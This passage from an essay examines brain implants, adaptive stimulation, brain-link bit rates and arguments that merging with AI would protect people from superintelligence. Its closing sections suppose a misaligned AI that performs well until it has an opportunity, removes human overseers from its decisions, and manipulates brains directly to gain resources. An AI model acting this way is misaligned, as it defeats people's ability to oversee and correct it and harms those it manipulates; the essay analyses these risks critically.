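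Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have used the same device for depression, which is harder because depression has no electrical signature as obvious as a seizure's. *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes their trial, in which they look for a signature in each patient. Surgeons first implant ten temporary electrodes. Over ten days in hospital, the team tests where stimulation helps and searches the recordings for a biomarker, a pattern of activity that tracks the patient's symptoms. The surgeons then replace the temporary electrodes with the NeuroPace device, which senses at one target and stimulates at another. After the implant, the team builds the algorithm that detects the biomarker and triggers the pulses.

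So before the device acts alone, the team has to judge which symptoms to track, which pattern indicates them and how much of that pattern is too much. The evidence that this works is still limited. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review of implants for psychiatric illness, found only five suitable studies published between 2021 and 2024, one of them on depression. None had more than five participants.

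Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease is much closer to routine care, and in February 2025 the FDA approved a system made by Medtronic. Adaptive systems usually track the strength of beta waves, brain rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles a second, in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The device stimulates more strongly when beta activity rises and less strongly when it falls. Constant stimulation can cause involuntary movements and mood changes, so a lower average dose can reduce side effects and save the battery.

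The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that if a learning algorithm replaces the fixed rule, the controller would keep updating itself and could drift unnoticed from the behaviour that doctors tested. The essay proposes a pre-approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review whenever the device goes outside that range. It also proposes keeping every earlier version of the software so that doctors can go back to one that worked.

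### Rao's neural co-processor

Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wants to replace the hand-written rule entirely. His "neural co-processor" is a neural network that takes in brain activity and learns which stimulation to deliver. Suppose a stroke has cut the connection between the areas that plan a movement and the areas that carry it out. The network would read the plan on one side of the damage and stimulate the other side so that the hand moves as intended. In symbols, it has to

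choose *u* to minimise E[ *L*( *b*(*x*, *u*), *b*ₜ ) ]

Here *x* is the recorded brain activity, *u* is the stimulation, *b* is the behaviour that follows and *b*ₜ is the target behaviour. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the behaviour gets further from the target. It could be the squared distance between the hand and the cup, so that missing by 10 centimetres gives four times the loss of missing by 5. The formula uses an average, E, because the same stimulation doesn't always have the same effect.

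Engineers normally train a network by calculating how a small change in its output would change the loss, then adjusting the network in the direction that helps. That calculation has two factors:

change in *L* per change in *u* = (change in *L* per change in *b*) × (change in *b* per change in *u*)

The first factor is easy to compute because people wrote the formula for *L*. The second depends on how the brain responds, which nobody has a formula for. Rao therefore adds a second network, the emulator, which learns from trials to predict the behaviour that a given stimulation will produce. Once it predicts well, the engineers freeze it and use it in place of the patient's brain to estimate the second factor, passing the error backwards through it to the first network.

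Bryan and colleagues tested the design in 2022 on a simulated brain with three cortical areas of 100 artificial neurons each. Other researchers had fitted this model to data from monkeys grasping objects. Bryan's team simulated injuries by silencing half the neurons in one area or cutting the connections between two areas, and blurred the stimulation so that 16 simulated electrodes affected 100 neurons. The co-processor generally recovered 75 to 90 per cent of the lost performance. It failed when the injury destroyed the information about the object's shape and the simulated brain could not relearn it, because the co-processor then had no shape information to pass on.

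Some of the difficulties in the simulation matter more than the recovery figures. An untrained co-processor made performance worse than the injury alone had. An emulator that predicted the effects of random stimulation very accurately could still push the first network in unhelpful directions, so the researchers had to keep replacing it with one trained on stimulation close to what the co-processor was currently using. When the simulated sensors drifted, reaching 85 per cent recovery took 282,000 rounds of training instead of 93,000, and a patient can't provide anything like that much data.

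Later work has tried to reduce the burden on patients. *Coprocessor Actor Critic* (2024) first trains an algorithm to perform the task itself, then to produce the same actions through stimulation, which requires fewer trials on the patient. It too used a computer model of an injured brain. In *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025), Bryan, Schwock and colleagues used recordings they had collected earlier from two macaques with neurons genetically altered to respond to light. With less than 20 minutes of data per session, their model learned to predict how brain activity would respond to light pulses, and made each prediction in under 0.2 milliseconds.

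A year later the group reported, in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026), that models trained to make such predictions from 1,000 calibration trials in a single session were practically useless in 16 of 40 sessions. Pretraining on earlier sessions cut the failures to 1 in 40 and raised the average share of variation that the model predicted from 17 to 40 per cent. A model pretrained on one monkey could also adapt to the other, which suggests that differences between brains may be less of an obstacle than they seem, at least for this kind of response in these two animals.

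Even the better model leaves 60 per cent of the variation unexplained. The predictions used real monkey recordings, but the controllers in the 2025 work steered only simulated activity. None of these studies used a co-processor to steer a living brain.

### Who sets the loss

The co-processor has no goal apart from *L*, so whoever sets *L* sets what the stimulation steers the brain towards. Bryan and colleagues suggest that a loss could balance several aims, such as fewer symptoms, fewer side effects and longer battery life. Written out, that might be

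*L* = *w*₁ · symptoms + *w*₂ · side effects + *w*₃ · battery use

The weights *w* set how the controller trades one aim against another. If the manufacturer raised *w*₃ in a software update, the controller would allow more tremor to save power. The electrodes, the surgery and the consent form would stay the same. An intruder who could rewrite the weights could change the controller's behavior in the same way. The pre-approved range of settings that *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes would limit how strongly the device could push the brain, but not in which direction.

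An early experiment by the neuroscientist José Delgado, which Rao also recounts, shows what can go wrong when a device has a narrow target. Delgado's device detected spindles, brief bursts of rhythmic activity, in a monkey's amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Each time it detected one, it stimulated another region, with an effect like punishment. After six days, the spindles had fallen to 1 per cent of their normal level, but the monkey had also become quiet and withdrawn. Attempts to treat depression and other disorders in people this way gave inconsistent results.

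In Rao's stroke example, the patient's intention sets the target, and both the patient and the therapist can see if the hand misses the cup. Mood can't be checked this way. Someone has to choose which score or pattern of brain activity counts as healthy, and if the stimulation works, it also changes the state of mind in which the patient judges whether that choice was right.

### Steering the brain through the eyes

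Some of the most precise control of brain activity by AI has used only pictures, with no stimulation device. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial neural network that predicts how neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond to pictures. They used the network to generate images predicted to excite chosen sites as strongly as possible. When monkeys looked at these images, the targeted sites fired above naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control sites more independently than anyone had before, even when those sites responded to the same part of the picture, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

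In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan said that if researchers had a good model of the neurons involved in emotion, they could drive those neurons in ways that would help people with mood disorders. He hoped to reach the neurons through an area late in the visual pathway that feeds into the amygdala.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner that measures blood flow. The researchers fitted a model that used the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to new participants.

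In three people who read the sentences in mixed order, the first group of sentences raised activity 85.7 per cent above that for ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5 per cent. In four others, who read each type in blocks, the rise was 12.9 per cent and the fall 56.6 per cent. The effects went in the same direction both times, but their size depends so much on the set-up that the larger figures are a poor guide to how much control a language model has. When the researchers had the model rewrite sentences instead of choosing existing ones, it could still raise activity by 57 per cent but could not lower it.

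One sentence chosen to raise brain activity was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one chosen to lower it was "We were sitting on the couch." Surprising and slightly malformed sentences take more work to process, and that seems to be much of what the scanner measured. The experiment did not test whether a sentence changed what the participants felt or believed, so the higher activity is not evidence of persuasion.

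Still, the model predicted the responses of people it had no recordings from, and ordinary reading was enough to produce those responses. Unlike a sentence, an implant could act all day, reach areas that the senses don't drive directly, and leave the person no way to look away. But an AI could close a loop without an implant. With a headband that reads brain activity and a screen that shows text, it could choose a sentence, record the response, and use that response to choose the next sentence. A ban on brain stimulation would not cover that arrangement.

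## How much information a direct link could carry

Advocates of merging with AI often argue that people think fast but type slowly, so a faster connection out of the brain would let them keep up. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2018, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." In 2024 he predicted rates of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. On October 30, 2026, he wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing in a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

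A direct link would let people send more information only if the device can carry more than hands and mouths do and the person has more to send. Researchers have measured both, but their numbers depend heavily on what they count.

### Counting bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so it conveys 3 bits. A device that sometimes picks the wrong option conveys less, and the standard formula for the bits in each selection is

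*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of options and *P* is the probability that the device picks the right one. With ten options and 90 per cent accuracy, the three terms are 3.32, −0.14 and −0.65, which add up to about 2.5 bits. At 50 per cent accuracy the same ten options yield only 0.7 bits. Multiplying by the number of selections per second gives the bit rate.

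The formula holds only if every option is equally likely, the device is equally accurate on all of them, and its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. BCI experiments often don't meet these conditions, according to *Recovering Motor Activation with Chronic Peripheral Nerve Computer Interface*.

Neuralink's best-known figures come from a cursor task, in which one cell of a grid lights up and the user clicks on it as quickly as possible. The usual score for this kind of task is

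bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, *N* is 900 and each correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so one correct click a second scores 9.8 bits per second. Able-bodied people with a mouse typically manage 8 to 10. Several Neuralink participants, who can't move their hands, have reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). But a click conveys almost 10 bits only because the next target could be anywhere on the grid. Clicking "OK" in a dialogue box with two buttons conveys at most 1 bit.

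Typing shows the same problem. Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). At five characters a word, that is 3.3 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the rate is about 3 bits per second. Treating the 26 letters and the space as equally likely would give 4.75 bits per character, or about 16 bits per second for the same typing.

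A device can also extract far more information than its user can put to use. In *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, a study of people wearing EEG caps, the decoder extracted an average of 701 bits a minute when it predicted visual patterns, but only 183 bits a minute when people used the system to choose among 32 targets. Choosing one of 32 targets conveys at most 5 bits, and each choice took 1.5 seconds, so even a perfect decoder could not have exceeded 200 bits a minute. The decoder extracted about three and a half times as much information from the best participant's signal as from the worst participant's, but the best participant conveyed only 31 per cent more when choosing targets.

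### Speech and the fastest implants

Speech is the natural standard for judging an interface, and its bit rate also depends on what is measured. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words.

In late October 2026, Neuralink reported that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. At 1 bit per character, that is about 6 bits per second before deducting for errors. The company's goal of 140 words a minute, about the speed of ordinary speech, would be about 12 bits per second.

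Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports much higher rates for its Connexus implant, at more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, put surface grids at about 10 bits per second and devices in blood vessels at about 1, though these are estimates of competing technologies by a company's own researchers.

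The 200-bit figure comes from tests on sheep. The researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of pure tones, recorded activity in the auditory cortex, and had a neural network work out which tones the sheep had heard. They then calculated how much the network's predictions reduced uncertainty about which tones they had played. The preprint *SONIC* explains that this method treats the brain and the implant together as a noisy channel, with information entering through the senses and leaving through the device. The test shows that the electrodes and wireless link can carry 200 bits per second. But the sheep weren't trying to express anything, and the researchers controlled the pace of the tones. Paradromics cautions against expecting the result to carry over directly to other uses.

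If an implant can already read tones at 200 bits per second, five times the information rate of speech, hardware may not be the main obstacle for long. The harder problem is whether a person can produce that much information to send.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that people don't. They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, they count which key is pressed but not how hard.

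| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing at 120 words a minute | 2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Following English speech at 160 words a minute | 2.7 words × 5 characters × 1 bit | 13 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

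The Rubik's cube is the most relevant example for the argument that slow fingers are the bottleneck. In blindfolded competitions, players study the cube first and then solve it without looking, which separates perception from movement. They tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying would take much less time than turning.

One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the senses take in roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses, and they say nobody has explained why.

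"The Unbearable Slowness of Being", by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, calls the feeling that we think much faster than we can speak "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do or think any one of about 1,000 things in the next second. Because each is available, they all seem to be happening at once, but the person can only do or think them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

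"Ten" is a rough figure, but other estimates are also far below a million. The same survey lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the processes that select what reaches conscious attention.

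Critics have mostly questioned what the figure covers. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Those higher rates would matter for controlling a robotic leg but are less relevant to explaining a problem to an AI, because the adjustments that keep a person upright aren't part of what the person wants to say.

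There is also evidence against a constant rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier claims of a constant rate were based on simple choices between fixed options. When people tracked a moving target, the rate rose with the difficulty of the task, which suggests that people often process only as much as they need to. However, several of Zheng and Meister's numbers come from world records, where people were presumably performing at their limit.

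A more serious problem is that all these measurements come from behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in what people do, and treats its size as an open empirical question. Jiang doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution, but the frequencies of their main rhythms barely changed, possibly because muscles kept working at about the same speed.

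A preprint that Neuralink listed in January 2026 found that the estimated number of independent dimensions in motor cortex activity keeps rising as researchers record more neurons. The extra dimensions give a decoder more to work with, but they don't show that the person is making more choices per second.

Detecting even a slow stream of decisions can require a very detailed recording. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a licence plate. Neuralink's plan to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000 therefore makes sense even if its users never send more than a few tens of bits per second, because they would make fewer errors.

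### Getting information in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the corresponding argument about input in 2014, in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. The retina can already transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex specialises in interpreting them. He argued that sending in more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that interpret the data also improved. Those parts make up most of the brain, so upgrading them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could build one wouldn't need to implant it in a person.

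Later measurements support his argument. If reading takes in at most 45 bits per second, an eye that delivers 10 million bits per second has more than 200,000 times the capacity that reading needs. A device that sent text straight to the visual cortex would add capacity to the part of the route that already has the most.

The comparison is different for people who have lost a sense. Cochlear implants deliver about 10 bits per second in speech recognition, according to *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, and that can be enough for a deaf person to follow a conversation. Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people may not need a visual implant either, because a computer could describe the scene aloud at a rate they can absorb. Angle, who sells implants, agrees that this is probably more useful today but objects that it leaves out what many people want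 back, since reading about the Grand Canyon isn't the same as seeing it. His objection is a good one, because bits measure how well someone can do a task, and people also value the experience.

Bostrom's further objection to sending thoughts directly from one brain to another was that each brain represents concepts in its own way, according to the reading-group summary *SRG 4*. Decoders have since overcome part of this problem by translating each person's brain patterns into a shared format, such as English text.

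Writing a concept into a brain is much harder, because a device would have to find the pattern that represents the concept in that particular brain, then reproduce the pattern with imprecise stimulation. Physical skills have an extra obstacle. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose brain activity fits their own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else wouldn't make that person a pianist. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write facts and abstract concepts directly into a brain.

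### What words leave out

Advocates can reply that bit rates are the wrong measure, because some thoughts can't be put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. A decoder that captured the mental image could replace a long description, and might convey something that no description could.

A mental image might contain less detail than it seems to, though. Zheng and Meister point out that people feel they see a whole scene sharply but see only the centre of their gaze that way, and the same may be true of imagined scenes. If so, an AI that turned a mental image into a detailed picture would have to invent most of the detail, much as a language model fills in words that a speech decoder misses. The picture could still be useful if the user checked it.

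The case for a wider link is stronger for preferences and half-formed ideas, because the brain contains many signals that nobody has to choose to send. Jiang lists attention, emotion, fatigue, error signals and actions prepared but not carried out. The 10-bit limit applies to deliberate choices, so it wouldn't stop a device from reading all these signals at once. An AI that detected its user's confusion could explain something again before being asked.

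But such signals aren't yet messages. A word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and a person can prepare an action and then cancel it. Jiang argues that a decoded state becomes communication only when the person recognises it, confirms it and is willing to take responsibility for it. Confirming takes attention, which slows the link down again. An AI could save time by skipping the confirmation and acting on its best guess, but the extra speed would come from its predictions about the person.

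Good predictions also reduce the need for a fast link. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that in October, Neuralink's engineers built a function that lets a participant think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an agent running Musk's AI model Grok then carries out on the computer. The company presented this as a first illustration of what a faster link would make possible, but it illustrates at least as well why one may be unnecessary, because a request of a few words can start a long piece of work. As agents need fewer instructions, users spend more of their time deciding what to ask for and judging the result, and a faster link would help little with either.

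Delay may matter more than bit rate. A link can have a high bit rate and still respond too slowly to steer a car. Paradromics demonstrates the effect of delay with a Super Mario game, which becomes clumsy with 200 milliseconds of added delay and unplayable with 500. A short delay lets people correct a movement while they are making it, which is a large part of what makes a robotic arm feel like their own. It could also make an AI feel like the user's own if the AI finishes their sentences or shows options as they think. A link could therefore feel much more like merging with an AI even if it carried no more information than a phone call.

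### How much of the premise survives

A direct link can greatly speed up communication for people who can't speak or type. The man with ALS in Card and colleagues' study went from about 6 words a minute to 56, or from roughly half a bit per second to almost 5. Healthy people have less to gain, because a fast typist already produces about 10 bits per second and a speaker about 13. An implant might help slow typists and let people give silent commands while their hands are full, but nobody has shown that it would let healthy people express ideas a hundred times faster. People may have a faster stream of thought that nobody has discovered, and an experiment in which healthy users deliberately sent 100 bits per second of new material would be good evidence for it.

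The premise is even weaker for input. Someone with working eyes already receives far more information than they can understand, and no experiment has shown that brain stimulation makes people understand faster.

Beyond a few tens of bits per second, most of what a faster link carried out of the brain would probably be signals people don't choose to send. These signals would do more to help the AI understand its user than to help the user keep up with the AI.

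## Whether merging with AI would protect people from AI

The best-known argument for merging with AI is that it would protect people from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Advocates of this argument expect companies to build one. They fear that nobody will know by then how to make an AI pursue what its developers or users intend, a problem called alignment. A misaligned superintelligence could work against people, who might be unable to stop it.

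In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ways BCIs might help protect people from AI. They could make people more intelligent, merge people with AI systems, or supply data from which an AI learns what people want. The pseudonymous writer niplav credits Long with this division in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, which collects arguments on both sides. The three approaches need different devices. An AI can learn from brain recordings without stimulating a brain, and a person could in principle become smarter with no AI involved.

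The case for enhancement is that alignment is a hard research problem, and smarter researchers would have a better chance of solving it. A BCI might let someone look up a fact during a conversation, hold eleven things in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated idea whole instead of explaining it. If BCIs made people intelligent enough, they might not need to build superintelligent machines.

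The argument for using brain data is that developers learn what people want mainly from what people write and which AI answers they prefer. Brain recordings could show the reactions behind those preferences, so the AI would have to infer less.

Merging promises the most, because it would leave no separate AI to turn against anyone.

### The case for becoming one with AI

In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk told Altman (2016) that phones and computers already form a digital extension of each person, held back by a slow connection. If everyone who wanted a faster connection could have one, he said, nobody would have to fear an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI, collectively". He presented this as the best outcome he could think of rather than something he advocated, but later said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according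 to Axios' *Elon Musk*.

In 2016, Musk at first worried less about an AI developing a will of its own than about a person or government seizing a powerful AI. Giving everyone access to AI might guard against that, but ordinary AI assistants would work just as well as brain implants. Only the danger from the AI itself is a reason to connect it to the brain.

Altman's 2017 essay, also called *The Merge*, argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so people and machines should form a single team. Otherwise, Altman wrote, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer.

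Altman didn't think merging required electrodes, and he counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as one form of it. But a friend's interests can differ from one's own, so friendship would not remove the conflict he worried about. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that his single team would have to include all humans and all machines from then on. A laboratory that built one powerful AI and connected it to nobody would create a rival species again.

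Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017) reports Musk's explanation of why a merged AI would stop being a rival. The explanation relies on a simplified picture of the brain in which the limbic system produces urges such as hunger and the cortex does the reasoning. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". With a fast enough link, Musk argued, an AI would become a third layer that felt just as much like oneself, so when it solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it. He argued that the more separate the AI remained, "the more likely it is to turn on us."

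Urban had trouble keeping this idea clear. One night it made sense to him that the AI would simply be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both. Even if people could feel that an AI was them, the feeling would not make them safe, because the AI could still have different goals. If it did, experiencing its plans as their own ideas would make the difference harder for them to notice.

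The comparison with the limbic system also fails, as niplav notes, because the limbic system is not an agent that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. The limbic system and the cortex also depend on the same body and on each other, whereas an AI in a data centre could keep running without its user.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made a more modest case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted developers to build tools that people think with, instead of AI that works alone. One example was an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns revising a draft. BCIs would come later and cut the time for an exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. If people gave feedback at every step, he argued, they would have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would have fewer chances to go badly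 wrong on its own.

Buterin also worried that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people as pets with no say in the future, as he told Rob Wiblin in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours. He expects superintelligence to run the world, so he would rather it were human. He also suggested that a large BCI industry would have a financial reason to campaign against AI that is fully separate from humans. Such a campaign seems less likely now that OpenAI is the largest investor in Merge Labs, because a company with a stake in both technologies has little reason to campaign against either.

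### What they have said since

Buterin has kept to his position. According to BlockTempo, he wrote in January 2025 that AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning powerful machines with a person inside, and that AI done wrong is a new form of independent, self-replicating life. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026), he discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the importance of continuing to think for oneself, which doesn't require an implant.

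Musk has moved further from the idea of a future in which people are the AI, though he still has concerns about AI safety. In July 2026 he said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to have lost control in ten, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he returned to the image of humanity as a bootloader for AI, which he had long used as a warning, and said that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

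His own dates are a problem for his argument. He told Urban in 2017 that superintelligence should not arrive too far ahead of an interface for merging with it. If AI overtakes humanity around 2031, Neuralink will at best have been selling an implant for a year or two, to people with ALS, and Merge Labs is working on a timescale of decades. Wiblin made the same objection to Buterin, that dangerous AI would probably come first. Buterin had already said that he might be wrong about the route and that people should probably explore about ten routes at once. He replied to Wiblin's other objection, about competition, but not to the one about timing.

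Musk also offered a newer version of the safety argument in September 2026, summarised in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He said that even a friendly AI would find communicating with people painfully slow, as a person would find talking to a tree, so anything that speeds up human communication improves alignment. He put the peak human rate at about 100 bits per second, ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate. But someone who wants to look after a tree can find out what it needs without the tree talking faster, and a tree's ability to talk would not stop someone who wants timber. A faster link would help an AI that already cares about its user, without giving that concern to an AI that lacks it.

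### What exactly would merge

niplav's most basic objection is that nobody has explained what merging would consist of. The proposals that come closest to an explanation assign the person a definite job:

- **Judge.** The AI describes possible outcomes, the person's brain signals show how desirable each one is, and the AI works towards the best.
- **Supervisor.** The person follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and stops it when the reasoning looks wrong.
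- **Planner.** People do the long-term planning, where misaligned goals would do the most damage, and the AI handles the short-term steps.
- **Override.** The person can replace whatever the AI is about to do with a different action.

An advocate can fairly reply that the idea could be right even though it is vague, and that these jobs could become real designs. The planner in particular is close to what Buterin wants. But people could do all four jobs with a keyboard and a screen. The added safety would come from dividing the work between person and AI, and a BCI would only make that arrangement faster.

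The next objection from niplav is that merging only makes interaction faster. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 steps a second and its supervisor can check one of them, or 0.1 per cent. Doubling the supervisor's speed raises that share to 0.2 per cent, but doubling the AI's speed as well brings it back to 0.1 per cent.

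Speed might still matter in an emergency, when stopping an AI a second earlier could prevent harm. When Urban asked whether a higher-bandwidth connection would be enough given how much faster computers think, Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubts that it would help much. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he says the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. A supervisor has to understand what an AI is doing before deciding to stop it, and a faster connection doesn't shorten the time that takes.

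### The human as the slowest part

Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours. Ten of those hours have to stay human, because someone must set the aim, make the important decisions and check the result. An AI does the rest 100 times faster. If *s* is how many times faster than now the person works,

total hours = 10 / *s* + 90 / 100

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 100 |
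| Person with AI | 10 + 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Person at double speed with AI | 5 + 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Person does only 1 hour, AI does 99 | 1 + 0.99 | 1.99 |
| AI alone | 100 / 100 | 1 |

Doubling the person's speed saves five hours, but the AI alone is still almost six times as fast as the pair. For the pair to come within 10 per cent of the AI's time, the person would have to work at 50 times their original speed. If the next AI is ten times faster, the pair with the doubled-speed person needs 5.09 hours and the AI alone needs 0.1, so the pair takes about 51 times as long as the AI, up from about 6.

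Doubling is also a generous assumption for a BCI. If the person spends nine of the ten hours reading and thinking and one hour typing instructions, a BCI that made the typing instantaneous would cut the total only from 10.9 hours to 9.9.

A company in this position would probably remove the person gradually. Letting the AI take over nine of the ten hours of human work saves more time than doubling the person's speed, and it requires no surgery. The human share could shrink a little with each new model while the company kept saying that a human was in charge.

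Wiblin made the same point to Buterin with an analogy. Someone designing a machine to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build it around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Similarly, the competition that forces companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human. Buterin replied that flying is easy to specify, while much of human intelligence evolved for politics, deception and other social games that are hard to write down. Developers also train AI on enormous amounts of human text and video, so in a sense they are already building the plane around a bird. This is a good reason to think that people can contribute for a while, but a weaker reason to keep them connected to the AI, because an AI that has learned from human text no longer needs its writers present. Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually push people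 out.

Two things could work against that pressure. One is that oversight can be worth what it costs. In the example, keeping the person adds 9.9 hours to each task, so a company gains from it when

*p* × *c* × *C* > 9.9

where *p* is the chance that the AI alone makes a serious mistake, *c* is the share of such mistakes that the person catches, and *C* is the cost of one, measured in hours of work. If the AI fails once in 100 tasks, the person catches 90 per cent of the failures, and each would cost 2,000 hours, oversight saves 18 hours per task and is worth paying for. If the AI improves to one failure in 1,000 tasks, the saving falls to 1.8 hours, and the company is better off without the person.

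This calculation can mislead a company about safety. The company estimates *p* from past performance, but a misaligned AI might perform well until it had an opportunity to do something else. The company also counts only its own costs, so if a failure would mostly hurt other people, it will set *C* too low and drop the supervisor too early.

A government could also require by law that humans approve certain decisions, even when this causes delays, much as aviation rules require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit. Such a rule could work within one industry in one country. But to protect against superintelligence, it would have to cover every developer who might gain by leaving the human out, and Wiblin called insisting on AI–human hybrids at all times "a heavy lift".

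Buterin supports merging with AI partly because he thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a very powerful world government prevents it. But merged humans would stay in charge only if somebody stopped competitors from running AI without humans. Governments that could enforce that everywhere could probably also stop anyone from building the dangerous AI, and then people would have much less need to merge with it for protection.

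### Connecting a brain to an AI with other goals

If people merge with an AI that turns out to be misaligned, anyone who can change its goals or block its actions is an obstacle to whatever it is trying to achieve, so it has a reason to remove them from its decision-making. AI researchers call this a convergent instrumental goal, because it would be useful to agents with very different final aims. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser, meaning an agent that always chooses whatever best serves a fixed goal.

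Advocates of merging could challenge niplav's stated assumption that AI systems are maximisers. Many current systems act more from a mixture of habits than in pursuit of one goal, and such a system might have no stable reason to get rid of its user. Advocates could also argue that if people did all the long-term planning, the AI would have no plans of its own for them to obstruct. Both replies depend on the AI being fairly safe to begin with, rather than on the brain link making it safe.

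A connection that can stimulate the brain adds the danger of direct manipulation. People have some defences against manipulation through speech and text, because humans have been trying to manipulate one another for as long as they have talked. But niplav points out that the brain did not evolve to resist an opponent acting directly on its neurons. An AI that could do this might take control of a person and use them to get more computers or factories. Shulman says nobody should give an AI they don't trust the ability to read from and write to human brains.

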